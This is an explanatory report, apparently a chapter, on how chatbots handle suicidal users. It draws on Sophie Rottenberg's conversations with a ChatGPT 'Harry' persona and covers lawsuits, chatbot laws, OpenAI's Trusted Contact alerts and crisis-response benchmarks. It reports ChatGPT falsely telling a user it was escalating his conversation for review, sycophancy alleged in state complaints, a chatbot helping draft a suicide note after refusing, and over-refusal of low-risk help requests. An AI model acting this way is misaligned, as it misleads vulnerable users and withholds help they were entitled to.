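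The number of such suits against OpenAI had grown quickly to about two dozen by late July, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that it could soon reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The judge was only beginning to plan how to handle them, and Swift reported that the litigation could last for years, so a verdict is unlikely soon.

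More suits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle, on undisclosed terms, Garcia's suit and others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Intelligibberish's *78 AI Chatbot Bills in 27 States* (2026). Settlements leave open what a plaintiff would have had to prove at trial.

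### The states sue

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing what OpenAI tells parents about its parental controls. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. These eight states use the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, but each state is suing in its own courts.

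*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The attorneys general allege that ChatGPT has promoted suicide, assisted with it or failed to discourage it, and that it has given dangerous medical advice. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. A second set of claims concerns the collection of children's data.

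This approach is closer to Reiley's complaint about a faulty consumer product than a wrongful-death suit is. A state that sues over deceptive marketing usually doesn't have to prove that the product killed a particular person, and it can seek penalties and changes to the product on behalf of everyone who used it. Rottenberg's messages would be relevant evidence, especially her questions about psychiatric drugs and doses, though only her family and NPR can check the answers she received. But the suits emphasise children and what OpenAI told their parents, and neither New York nor the District of Columbia, where she had lived, is among the nine plaintiffs.

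### Which chatbot laws would cover Harry

Eleven states, including New York and California, had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The District of Columbia, where Rottenberg was probably living when she told ChatGPT about her plan, was not among them. None of the laws in the table below was in force during her lifetime, so the question here is what they would require if someone wrote the same messages now.

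| Law or bill | Status | Covers adults? | Covers ChatGPT playing Harry? | Requires more than a referral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | In force since November 2025 | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Probably | Slightly: also limits suicide content |
| Illinois AI therapy law | In force since August 2025 | Yes | Unclear | No referral rule; bans unlicensed AI therapy |
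| Washington HB 2225 | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes | Probably | Slightly: also limits self-harm content |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes: "additional intervention" |
| Federal GUARD Act | Bill, in Senate committee in April 2026 | In part | Probably, in part | No, but bars claims to be a licensed therapist |
| Federal CHATBOT Act | Bill, introduced April 2026 | No | Not for a 29-year-old | Parental controls |

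Whether these laws would reach this case depends largely on how each defines a companion chatbot. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but ChatGPT has other uses. CalMatters (2025) reported that the law would apply to ChatGPT, and Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, thinks this kind of definition may cover general assistants. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, it shouldn't matter that a user's prompt, rather than OpenAI, created Harry.

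The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a narrower definition, which closely follows New York's. The system must be "designed to simulate" a sustained, human-like relationship, and it must do so in three ways:

- by keeping information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation
- by asking unprompted questions about emotional topics
- by sustaining a dialogue about personal matters

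Harry certainly did the last of these, and ChatGPT's saved memories might satisfy the first. The requirement for unprompted questions is harder to meet, because in the published exchanges ChatGPT asked Rottenberg few questions, and those it did ask responded to something she had just written. Clinicians criticised it for asking her too little, and for the same reason it might fall outside these two laws. OpenAI could also argue that it designed ChatGPT as an assistant and that the Harry persona was the work of someone on Reddit.

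### What the laws would have required in reply

The New York, California, Washington and Oregon laws all require companies to have a protocol for referring users who mention suicide, including adults, to crisis services. ChatGPT's six-step reply to Rottenberg's message about intermittent suicidal thoughts listed 988, so it would have met that requirement. Its reply to her November plan, at least as Reiley printed it, gave no hotline. This might have broken California's law, though ChatGPT had probably already given her the number.

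The suicide note shows more clearly how the laws differ. California requires a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", which seems to cover a suicide note. Oregon's protocol has to prevent content that encourages suicide, and Washington's has to prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it. A letter meant to comfort a person's parents doesn't clearly do any of these.

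Only Oregon's law covers users who continue to express suicidal thoughts or intent after a referral. The company must have used "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes further. Rottenberg's case fits this well, since she seems to have mentioned her plan after receiving the list with 988 on it. But the law doesn't define the further intervention, as Gluck points out. A court might look to the 988 Lifeline's rules for counsellors, while a company might decide that a second, firmer message was enough.

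The law's sponsor, State Senator Lisa Reynolds, seems to have been thinking mainly of the referral. In a radio interview with Geoff Norcross, published as Frost's *Oregon lawmakers among the first to pass protections for kids using chatbots* (2026), she described a link to 988 or a youth line. Reynolds, a paediatrician, said the Raine case had prompted the bill and mentioned that chatbots had helped people write suicide notes.

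Several laws also require reminders that the user is talking to a machine, as Reiley has asked for. For adults, California and Oregon require a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Washington requires one at the start and then every three hours, and MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that New York's reminders are also every three hours. Rottenberg would probably have learned nothing new from such reminders, since she had pasted in the persona prompt herself.

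### Who can enforce them

California and Oregon let an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The injury must result from the violation, so a bereaved family would again have to prove causation. Washington also allows private suits, under its consumer protection law. New York leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. Oregon requires a similar public report. The figures will show how often chatbots gave out a hotline, but not whether anyone called it or what the chatbot said next.

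OpenAI praised Newsom for signing California's law, Newsday reported, but Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media called it "basically a Nothing Burger" and said industry pressure had weakened it. A bill to amend the law's section on notices and suicide protocols was before an Assembly committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

Steyer's criticism seems fair when applied to Rottenberg's messages. ChatGPT already did most of what the law requires, but its replies still included no question about her plan.

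### Illinois and the word "therapist"

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

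The ban covers adults and clearly applies to a company that sells an AI therapist. Whether it applies to ChatGPT is less clear. OpenAI did not advertise therapy and says that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care, but ChatGPT told Rottenberg that it was her personal therapist and gave her months of advice about her mental health. Whether this counts as "providing" therapy depends on whether the test is what a company sells or what its product does when a user asks.

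If Illinois applied the ban to ChatGPT, the obvious way to comply would be for ChatGPT to refuse to act as a therapist. Its replies would then carry less false authority, but they wouldn't necessarily be better, because Rottenberg could have sent the same messages without the Harry persona, and the Act has no rules for how a chatbot should answer someone who is suicidal.

Illinois legislators were considering further bills in May 2026, including one that would make companies liable for harm, according to Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* (2026). Tennessee has also passed a law on mental health and AI, which WashU Law lists as taking effect on 1 July 2026.

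### Congress and the laws for children

The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill led by Josh Hawley of Missouri, would ban companion chatbots for minors, but another part of it could have mattered to an adult like Rottenberg. As introduced in October 2025, the bill would forbid any chatbot to represent itself as a licensed professional, including a therapist, and would require chatbots to state regularly that they do not provide psychological services. These rules would apply to general-purpose chatbots, regardless of who wrote the persona prompt. A company could argue that Harry claimed to be a therapist but never claimed a licence.

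The Senate Judiciary Committee scheduled a session on the bill for 30 April 2026. Before the session, parents who say chatbots harmed their children wrote to senators asking for strict protections, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026).

The rival CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require AI companies to build family accounts that let parents control how their children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) calls the bill an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive the First Amendment challenges that many state laws on children's online safety have faced.

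California's newest laws are also for children. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed bills that, among other things, limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that the bills also penalise technology companies for harm to children. Maria Raine brought a photograph of her son to an event for the new laws.

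Focusing on children has political advantages, since almost everyone agrees that they need protection, and adults have a stronger claim to talk to a chatbot as they please. But it leaves out Rottenberg, Shamblin and most of the people OpenAI counts as showing signs of suicidal planning. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model for state legislators from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, would protect every user and treat chatbots as products. Its promoters compare chatbots to a charger that starts a fire.

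### Google and the exemptions

Technology companies have helped shape several of the state laws. Reynolds negotiated Oregon's text with TechNet, a lobby group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, and got the group to take a neutral position. The law still includes a right to sue.

Bills in six other states then copied much of Oregon's structure but gave companies more protection. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, compared the bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exclude companies such as Google and Meta. The bills also limited how victims could sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. The extra rules for children applied only if the company was fairly certain of a user's age.

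Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said supplying the text of bills is a familiar lobbying tactic. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill but said Google had been consistent about what it wanted.

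The industry objects to parts of these bills. The Chamber of Progress argues that Hawaii's provisions on minors could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about people's behavior, and Bagchi says there is no way to verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy. This is a reasonable concern about the rules for children. In support of limits on lawsuits, commercial interests have long argued that private suits encourage frivolous litigation. Neither argument is a reason for a chatbot inside a search engine or a social network to follow weaker suicide rules than the same chatbot on its own website.

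The exemption for embedded chatbots probably wouldn't have affected Rottenberg, who used ChatGPT itself. The limits on private suits could have mattered more. Where only an attorney general can enforce the law, a family depends on that office having the staff and interest to act. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that worked on Oregon's bill, warned that many of these offices do not have the money.

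Four of the six states had passed chatbot laws by June, though not always through the bills that Transformer examined. Nebraska passed a different bill, and its law and Idaho's both take effect in July 2027.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* also proposes a federal rule, calling for disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient and "pause-and-direct" protocols when a query concerns self-harm. The proposal is in a section on protecting minors. Even if Congress extended it to adults, a chatbot that stopped the conversation and pointed Rottenberg to a hotline would have left nobody to ask her why she had chosen the days after Thanksgiving, or what it would take for her to tell her parents.

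## May 2026: alerts to a trusted contact, and whether a chatbot should tell anyone

In her New York Times essay, Laura Reiley asked whether "Harry" should have reported the danger to someone who could have intervened. She left the question open because she saw a conflict between people's freedom to make decisions about their own lives and the idea that an AI should follow something like a Hippocratic oath. ChatGPT could not contact anyone when her daughter used it. In May 2026, 15 months after Sophie's death, OpenAI began to introduce a limited feature for alerting a trusted contact.

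### When OpenAI calls the police

In August 2025 OpenAI said that, for privacy reasons, it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, wording that left room for a change. Its staff could report imminent and serious threats to others.

For adults, the self-harm policy seems unchanged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) states that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For self-harm, the post mentions crisis resources, encouragement to contact a professional or loved one, and advice to seek emergency help in the most serious cases.

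In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had since made its criteria for reporting users to the police more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention a target, a means or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. Sam Altman apologised to the town, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

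Rottenberg's November message gave a rough date for her planned suicide. If she had written the same thing about killing someone else, an OpenAI employee might now read it and consider calling the police. One reason to treat the two cases differently is that the target of a violent plan has not agreed to the risk and may have no other way of learning about it, while a suicidal user is the person whose privacy is at stake. But that reason is strongest when the user has made a settled decision, and Rottenberg wrote that she really didn't want to kill herself.

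OpenAI has already made an exception for minors. Its *Teen safety freedom and privacy* said that the company would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that human reviewers would decide whether to alert parents, probably hours after the system flagged a conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) promises to share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. OpenAI therefore accepts that a risk of suicide can justify calling the authorities, but it has not extended this policy to people of Rottenberg's age.

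### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults, which extends the alerts that parents can receive about a teenager's linked account. It works in five steps:

1. The user goes to ChatGPT's settings and names one adult, such as a friend or relative.
2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept it. The feature is inactive until they do.
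3. Automated systems look for messages that suggest a serious risk of suicide.
4. If the systems find one, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation, with the aim of finishing in under an hour. If they also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short notice.

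In the notice, OpenAI tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to check in. The notice includes no messages from the conversation. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* stresses that the feature is not an emergency service. In its sample notice, OpenAI reassures contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe.

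The warning in the fourth step gives the user a chance to speak to the contact first, and the suggested openings are a small step toward the help that Ursula Whiteside thought ChatGPT should have given Rottenberg. But the warning also alerts someone who wants to keep the secret. Users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI doesn't explain on either of its pages what happens if they do so while the reviewers are still reading.

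Because the notice is so short, its value depends on the conversation that follows. If Reiley had been the contact in November, she would have learned that suicide had come up, but not that her daughter had named a date or was misleading her therapist. Sophie could then have reassured her, as she did in December. A fuller notice would have been harder to explain away, but fewer people would agree in advance to let OpenAI send one.

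### Uptake and objections

OpenAI has not published figures on how many people have set up a contact, how many notices it has sent or what happened afterwards, though it told NPR in August 2026 that the feature had seen "good adoption".

Many users may not know about Trusted Contact. When Chatterjee looked into it for NPR in September, she had never received a message about it, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague who opened a new account did not see it mentioned either. When the colleague asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app, and corrected itself only when Chatterjee insisted.

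OpenAI replied that the feature did not yet work in voice mode. It said that in typed conversations ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That is a poor time to set one up, since the contact may take days to accept. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention expert at Johns Hopkins, would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Whiteside tried the set-up and found it simple, but thought it might have been harder if she had been very upset.

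Wilcox calls Trusted Contact a small step in the right direction, but objects that a user can get around it by switching to an account with no contact attached. Her concern seems justified. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, yet it found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. A suicidal person with two accounts has broken no rule, so OpenAI would have less reason to connect the accounts.

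She also worries that if the chosen person doesn't accept the invitation, it could add to the stress between them and the user. Someone might miss an email for a week for many reasons. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others, and an unanswered invitation could seem to confirm that. OpenAI recommends talking to the person before sending one. More broadly, Wilcox objects that the feature puts the responsibility back on the user.

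Independent evidence exists only for the parental alerts on which OpenAI based the feature. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers used more than a dozen newly linked teenage accounts to write explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alerts reached the parent accounts. The only alerts came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the total in its headline, but this is a rate of missed emergencies only if every prompt called for an alert.

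OpenAI disputes the result, saying in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that a link between accounts takes several hours to become active and that the researchers did not wait long enough. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced nothing.

The testers think the alerts depend on an account's history more than on how serious a message is. If the adult system works the same way, Rottenberg's months of messages might have been enough to set off an alert. Someone who writes to ChatGPT for the first time in a crisis would be less well protected.

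### Whether Rottenberg would have used it

Sophie almost certainly would not have turned on the alerts in the fall of 2024, since she had told Harry that she didn't plan to open up to anyone. An invitation to her mother or best friend would have raised the subject she was avoiding.

Whiteside and her colleagues ran focus groups with members of peer support groups for people who struggle with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. The participants, who had already told others about their suicidal thoughts, liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Lockman expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone, and doubts that a chatbot can help them overcome whatever stops them from reaching out.

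Rottenberg might have agreed to add a contact at two other points. One was before she became ill, when she was using ChatGPT to train for Kilimanjaro. If OpenAI had asked every new user for a contact, as a doctor's office does, she might have typed in a parent's email address without much thought. The other was after the call from West Virginia in December, when her parents knew she had been suicidal and she was anxious to reassure them. They could have asked her to add one of them, just as they asked for a list of daily habits, but they didn't know she was confiding in ChatGPT.

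With a trusted contact in place, her message about Thanksgiving would have been a strong candidate for an alert. The alert might have reached her parents when they knew only that she was anxious and sleeping badly, five or six weeks before her call from West Virginia. Her earlier message about intermittent suicidal thoughts would have been less likely to qualify.

An alert in January might have mattered more, because by then her parents believed the danger was over and a notice would have contradicted what she was telling them. Nothing published shows that she wrote about suicide to Harry that month, unless her three requests for a note date from then. Each request should have led to an alert, but the published accounts don't show how long before her death she made them, so it is unclear whether an alert would have come in time.

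But an alert might not have saved her, since her parents had already known about the December crisis for seven weeks when she died.

### How many alarms would be false

OpenAI has not published its detector's accuracy, so the following figures are only illustrative. By OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, 1,500 in a million users are at risk in a given week. Suppose the detector, like the classifier in the earlier example about messages, catches 99% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that human reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

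| | At risk | Not at risk | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | |
| Detector flags | 1,485 | 9,985 | 13% |
| Reviewers confirm | 1,337 | 499 | 73% |

About seven in eight of the detector's flags are false. Without human review, nearly 10,000 families or friends would receive a frightening message about someone who was not suicidal. Review cuts that to about 500 but raises the number of at-risk people the system misses from 15 to 163.

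If OpenAI applied the same detector to all of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, it would produce about 11.5 million flags a week. At five minutes per flag, OpenAI would need roughly 24,000 full-time reviewers, or 240 if only 1% of users had a trusted contact. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content it has to read. That may not be the team behind Trusted Contact, but any small team would struggle to meet a one-hour target unless the detector flagged far fewer conversations than in this example.

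The alert system is probably more accurate as an optional feature than it would be if it were compulsory for all users. People who have been suicidal before have more reason to sign up, so a larger share of enrolled users would be at risk. If that share were 5% instead of 0.15%, about 84% of the same detector's flags would be correct, even before anyone reviewed them.

A correct flag in this calculation means only that the person expressed a plan or intention, not that they would have attempted suicide. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which followed a workshop with AI companies, clinicians and people with lived experience, warns that any assessment has little power to predict what someone will do. At the US suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, fewer than three people in a million die by suicide in an average week. Even if the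 detector had flagged all of them, they would make up about one in 500 of its correct flags.

The other notices would still be useful, since a person with a plan may badly need a call from a friend, even if they would have survived the week without it. But the low odds are a reason to keep the first response mild.

### A compulsory safety plan

Reiley's idea of a compulsory safety plan would protect privacy best, because nobody else would learn anything.

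Some good evidence supports safety plans. In a 2018 study by Barbara Stanley and colleagues, suicidal patients made a safety plan in an emergency department and then received follow-up phone calls. Over six months, these patients had about 45% fewer episodes of suicidal behaviour than patients at hospitals that gave the usual care. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

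The patients also had a clinician to write the plan with and someone who phoned them afterwards, and a form in a chat window would provide neither. A user could open a different chatbot to avoid the form, and a user too distressed to finish it would lose the conversation. ChatGPT could prevent that loss by working through the plan one question at a time and letting the user keep talking even if they didn't finish it.

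### A counsellor who joins the conversation

Wilcox would like companies such as OpenAI to work with 988 so that a trained person could join the conversation and ask what was going on. Reiley told Hepburn that mental health professionals had raised similar ideas with her, and that privacy was the main obstacle. She doubted that AI companies would do this unless the law required it, because it would slow their growth.

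ChatGPT already offers part of this. When Hepburn tested it in March 2026, it displayed links for calling, texting or chatting with 988. But a user who follows one of these links has to start over with a stranger, while a counsellor who joined the existing conversation could read it with the user's permission.

This might have suited Rottenberg better than Trusted Contact. A counsellor could have asked about her plan in November without telling her parents, and she was already used to typing about it. But 988 counsellors can send emergency services without consent as a last resort, so her secret would not have been completely safe. Most suicidal callers say 988 helped them, but those callers had chosen to ring. According to the Partnership on AI, one of the problems companies have yet to solve is that some users prefer talking to AI and don't want a human to take over.

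Helplines would also need more staff. If one in ten of the 1.35 million people in NPR's weekly estimate accepted the offer, helplines around the world would have 135,000 more conversations a week.

### Telling relatives or the police without consent

A therapist who tells a relative without the client's agreement has at least met the client and often knows something about the family. OpenAI would have to work out whom to tell from the user's account and messages, and could easily choose someone the user had cut off for good reason.

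The most encouraging research on involving other people is about contacts the patients chose themselves. In a US trial run by Cheryl King and colleagues, teenagers in hospital because of suicide risk nominated adults to support them. Staff trained the adults and phoned them regularly for three months. When the researchers checked death records 11 to 14 years later, two of these teenagers had died, compared with 13 in a group of similar size that received only usual care. With so few deaths, the result is quite uncertain, but it lends some support to the idea behind Trusted Contact. It also suggests that OpenAI should give contacts more than a notice and a link to advice. It offers little support for contacting relatives the user did not choose.

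Of these options, only a police welfare check can reach someone who is alone and not answering the phone, but it requires OpenAI to know who and where the person is. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users* reports that critics asked what data the company could share with the authorities and how accurately it could find people at risk.

Welfare checks can do harm. Police have shot people during them, and a check can lead to an involuntary hospital stay. Natalia Emanuel and colleagues (2025) studied such stays in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by comparing patients who happened to see physicians more inclined to commit people with patients who saw physicians less inclined to do so. In cases where physicians would have disagreed, commitment roughly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the next three months. The finding doesn't apply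 to the clearest emergencies, in which every physician would have made the same decision, but a company working from chat messages would send the police to many people whose cases were not clear.

In early November, Rottenberg was describing a suicide plan that was weeks away. If police officers had gone to her door in Washington then, she would probably have given them the same reassurances she gave her parents in December.

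### Whether people would stop confiding

The argument for alerts starts with a message that OpenAI's systems held in November. It gave a plan and a rough date, and no human being knew about it. Most people would feel they had to do something if a friend sent them such a message. OpenAI already scans conversations for signs of danger, so it cannot easily claim that it has no way of noticing them.

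Reiley herself gave Hepburn the main argument against having chatbots report. She thinks many people confide in chatbots because a chatbot cannot "rat them out" to their families or have them put in a hospital against their will. If every chatbot reported suicidal thoughts, some of these people would write nothing, and ChatGPT could not suggest 988 or a therapist to them.

Nobody knows how many users would stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if it could alert someone. Trusted Contact largely avoids this problem because it affects only people who sign up, but Rottenberg probably would not have done so. A compulsory system would cover people like her only until they learned about it and stopped confiding in the chatbot.

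People also need to know the rules, and ChatGPT does not describe them reliably. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examined the conversations of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI. A suicidal user who read something similar might wait for help that was not coming, or delete the app for fear of being reported. OpenAI could reduce this risk by showing genuine warnings outside the chat, in a form the model cannot produce.

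### Forced treatment, surveillance and unsafe homes

Trusted Contact does not remove the risk of forced treatment. OpenAI won't call the police about a suicidal adult, but in its sample notice it advises a contact who fears for the person's immediate safety to call emergency services. A frightened parent may well call after reading two sentences from OpenAI. But a contact who knows the user can at least phone them before calling an ambulance, and can judge better than OpenAI whether one is necessary.

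The privacy objection is partly about who reads the messages. On its help page, OpenAI promises users with a trusted contact that their conversations won't go to human review without a warning. This protects users, although automated systems scan the messages first. Another worry is that a company with the staff and software for reporting may expand what it reports. Tumbler Ridge gives some grounds for this, since OpenAI had widened its criteria for reporting violence and, after ministers pressed it, promised to strengthen them further. The change may well have been right, but users who accept today's rules on suicide have no assurance that those rules will stay the same.

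Telling someone's violent partner about their suicidal thoughts, or telling parents who would throw them out, could make things worse. Letting users choose their own contact avoids most such cases, though a controlling partner could insist on being chosen. Leaving the user's messages out of the alert also helps, because they might reveal an affair, a pregnancy or a plan to leave.

Rottenberg's family was supportive, so a notice sent without her consent might have done a lot of good. But OpenAI would have had to send it without knowing what her family was like.

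## What independent tests in 2025 and 2026 found

Researchers outside the AI companies can rarely read people's private conversations with chatbots, so most write or simulate messages from invented users and grade the replies, as Scholich did in the small comparison with therapists. Later tests were much larger, and several included GPT-4o, the model that probably answered Rottenberg. OpenAI's tests mostly check whether a reply contains something forbidden, while some independent tests also check whether the reply would help.

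### Single questions in 2025

One early test appeared on 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued. HealthDay (2025) reports that Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, 100 times each. According to PsyPost, 13 mental health clinicians had first rated the risk of each question on a five-point scale. The researchers then counted how often each chatbot answered directly, which it should ideally do for low-risk questions but not for high-risk ones.

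The chatbots generally did well with the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions. But ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions, the second-highest level, 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. It also tended to avoid directly answering requests for therapeutic help, even a low-risk question about online resources for people with suicidal thoughts.

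Rottenberg had the opposite experience. She asked what to do about her suicidal thoughts and got a direct answer in six steps. The persona prompt or the model version may explain the difference. The RAND measure would probably have counted that reply as a success, because it records whether a chatbot answered, not how good the answer was.

A Stanford-led team tested chatbots as therapists and concluded that none could yet handle the demands of therapy, even with ideal prompting, DHInsights reports. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a research summary on an app maker's website, describes a published test in which a user mentioned losing a job and then asked a factual question that hinted at a suicide method. GPT-4o supplied the facts. Moen also reports that none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. If so, a chatbot built for mental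 health is not necessarily safer than a general-purpose one.

*Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested three models on more than 2,000 user messages. It found that developers' safety work plays a central role in how reliably a model responds to a crisis, beyond the model's size or whether its inner workings are public.

### What one message leaves out

In a single-message test, every chatbot gets the same input, so researchers can compare them fairly and repeat the test later. But Rottenberg got help with her note on the third request, so a single-message test would have recorded only a refusal.

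Small failure rates also add up over months. If a chatbot answered 99% of messages well and its mistakes were independent, someone who sent it 100 messages would have a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

Common Sense Media (2025) tested chatbots through teenagers' accounts and found that the chatbots missed warning signs scattered through a conversation. They kept giving general advice when they should have urgently directed the teenager to a professional. Rottenberg stated her suicidal thoughts, her plan and her concealment outright, but apparently in separate messages, which were more alarming together than individually.

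Fixed questions also lose their value if developers train a model on them, because the model will do well on those questions and perhaps no better on others. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

Researchers have tried two remedies. Some write a script of several user messages, but the next message is the same whatever the chatbot replies. Others have a second language model play a character and adapt to the replies as a person would. In both cases, another model usually grades the conversations because there are too many for people to read.

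### DistressBench

In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published a scripted test called *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. The situations range from loneliness and grief to planning a suicide and recovering from an attempt.

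Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten items. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items, added many more and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is the weight of the items it satisfies divided by the total weight of the checklist. For example, on a checklist with three items, a reply that names a crisis line (weight 18) and acknowledges the person's pain (12) but leaves out a calming step (10) scores 30 out of 40, or 75%.

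The researchers ran 25 models three times each, and a panel of three models graded the final reply in every conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the panel's agreement with individual clinicians averaged 0.73, while the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.64.

The median model scored 71.4% and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. Model answers edited by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians had the checklist in front of them and the chatbots did not. The scores varied a great deal by type of item:

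| What the items ask for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that it is not a clinician or a replacement for care | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| Steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Crisis lines and other resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Avoiding shaming or condescension | 98.2% | 99.2% |

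The models were good at avoiding harm but much worse at giving practical help. The low figure for disclaimers may matter least, because the model that drafted the checklists put a disclaimer on every one, whether or not the situation called for it.

Scores hardly changed with the urgency of the situation, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on a plan. Clinicians would want a chatbot to do better as the danger grows. The less detailed reply to Rottenberg's November plan in her log was disappointing in a similar way.

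Rein and colleagues also tested whether models failed because they could not do better. They took replies that had missed an item, paired each with one that satisfied it, and asked the model that had written the original reply which was the better message to send. Separately, they showed the model the item and asked which reply met it. In failures accounting for 85% of the lost weight, the model could identify the reply that met the item but had not chosen it as the better message. Most of the failures therefore seem to reflect what models have learned to treat as a good answer. Style explained part of the effect, because models chose the alternative more often when another model had written it.

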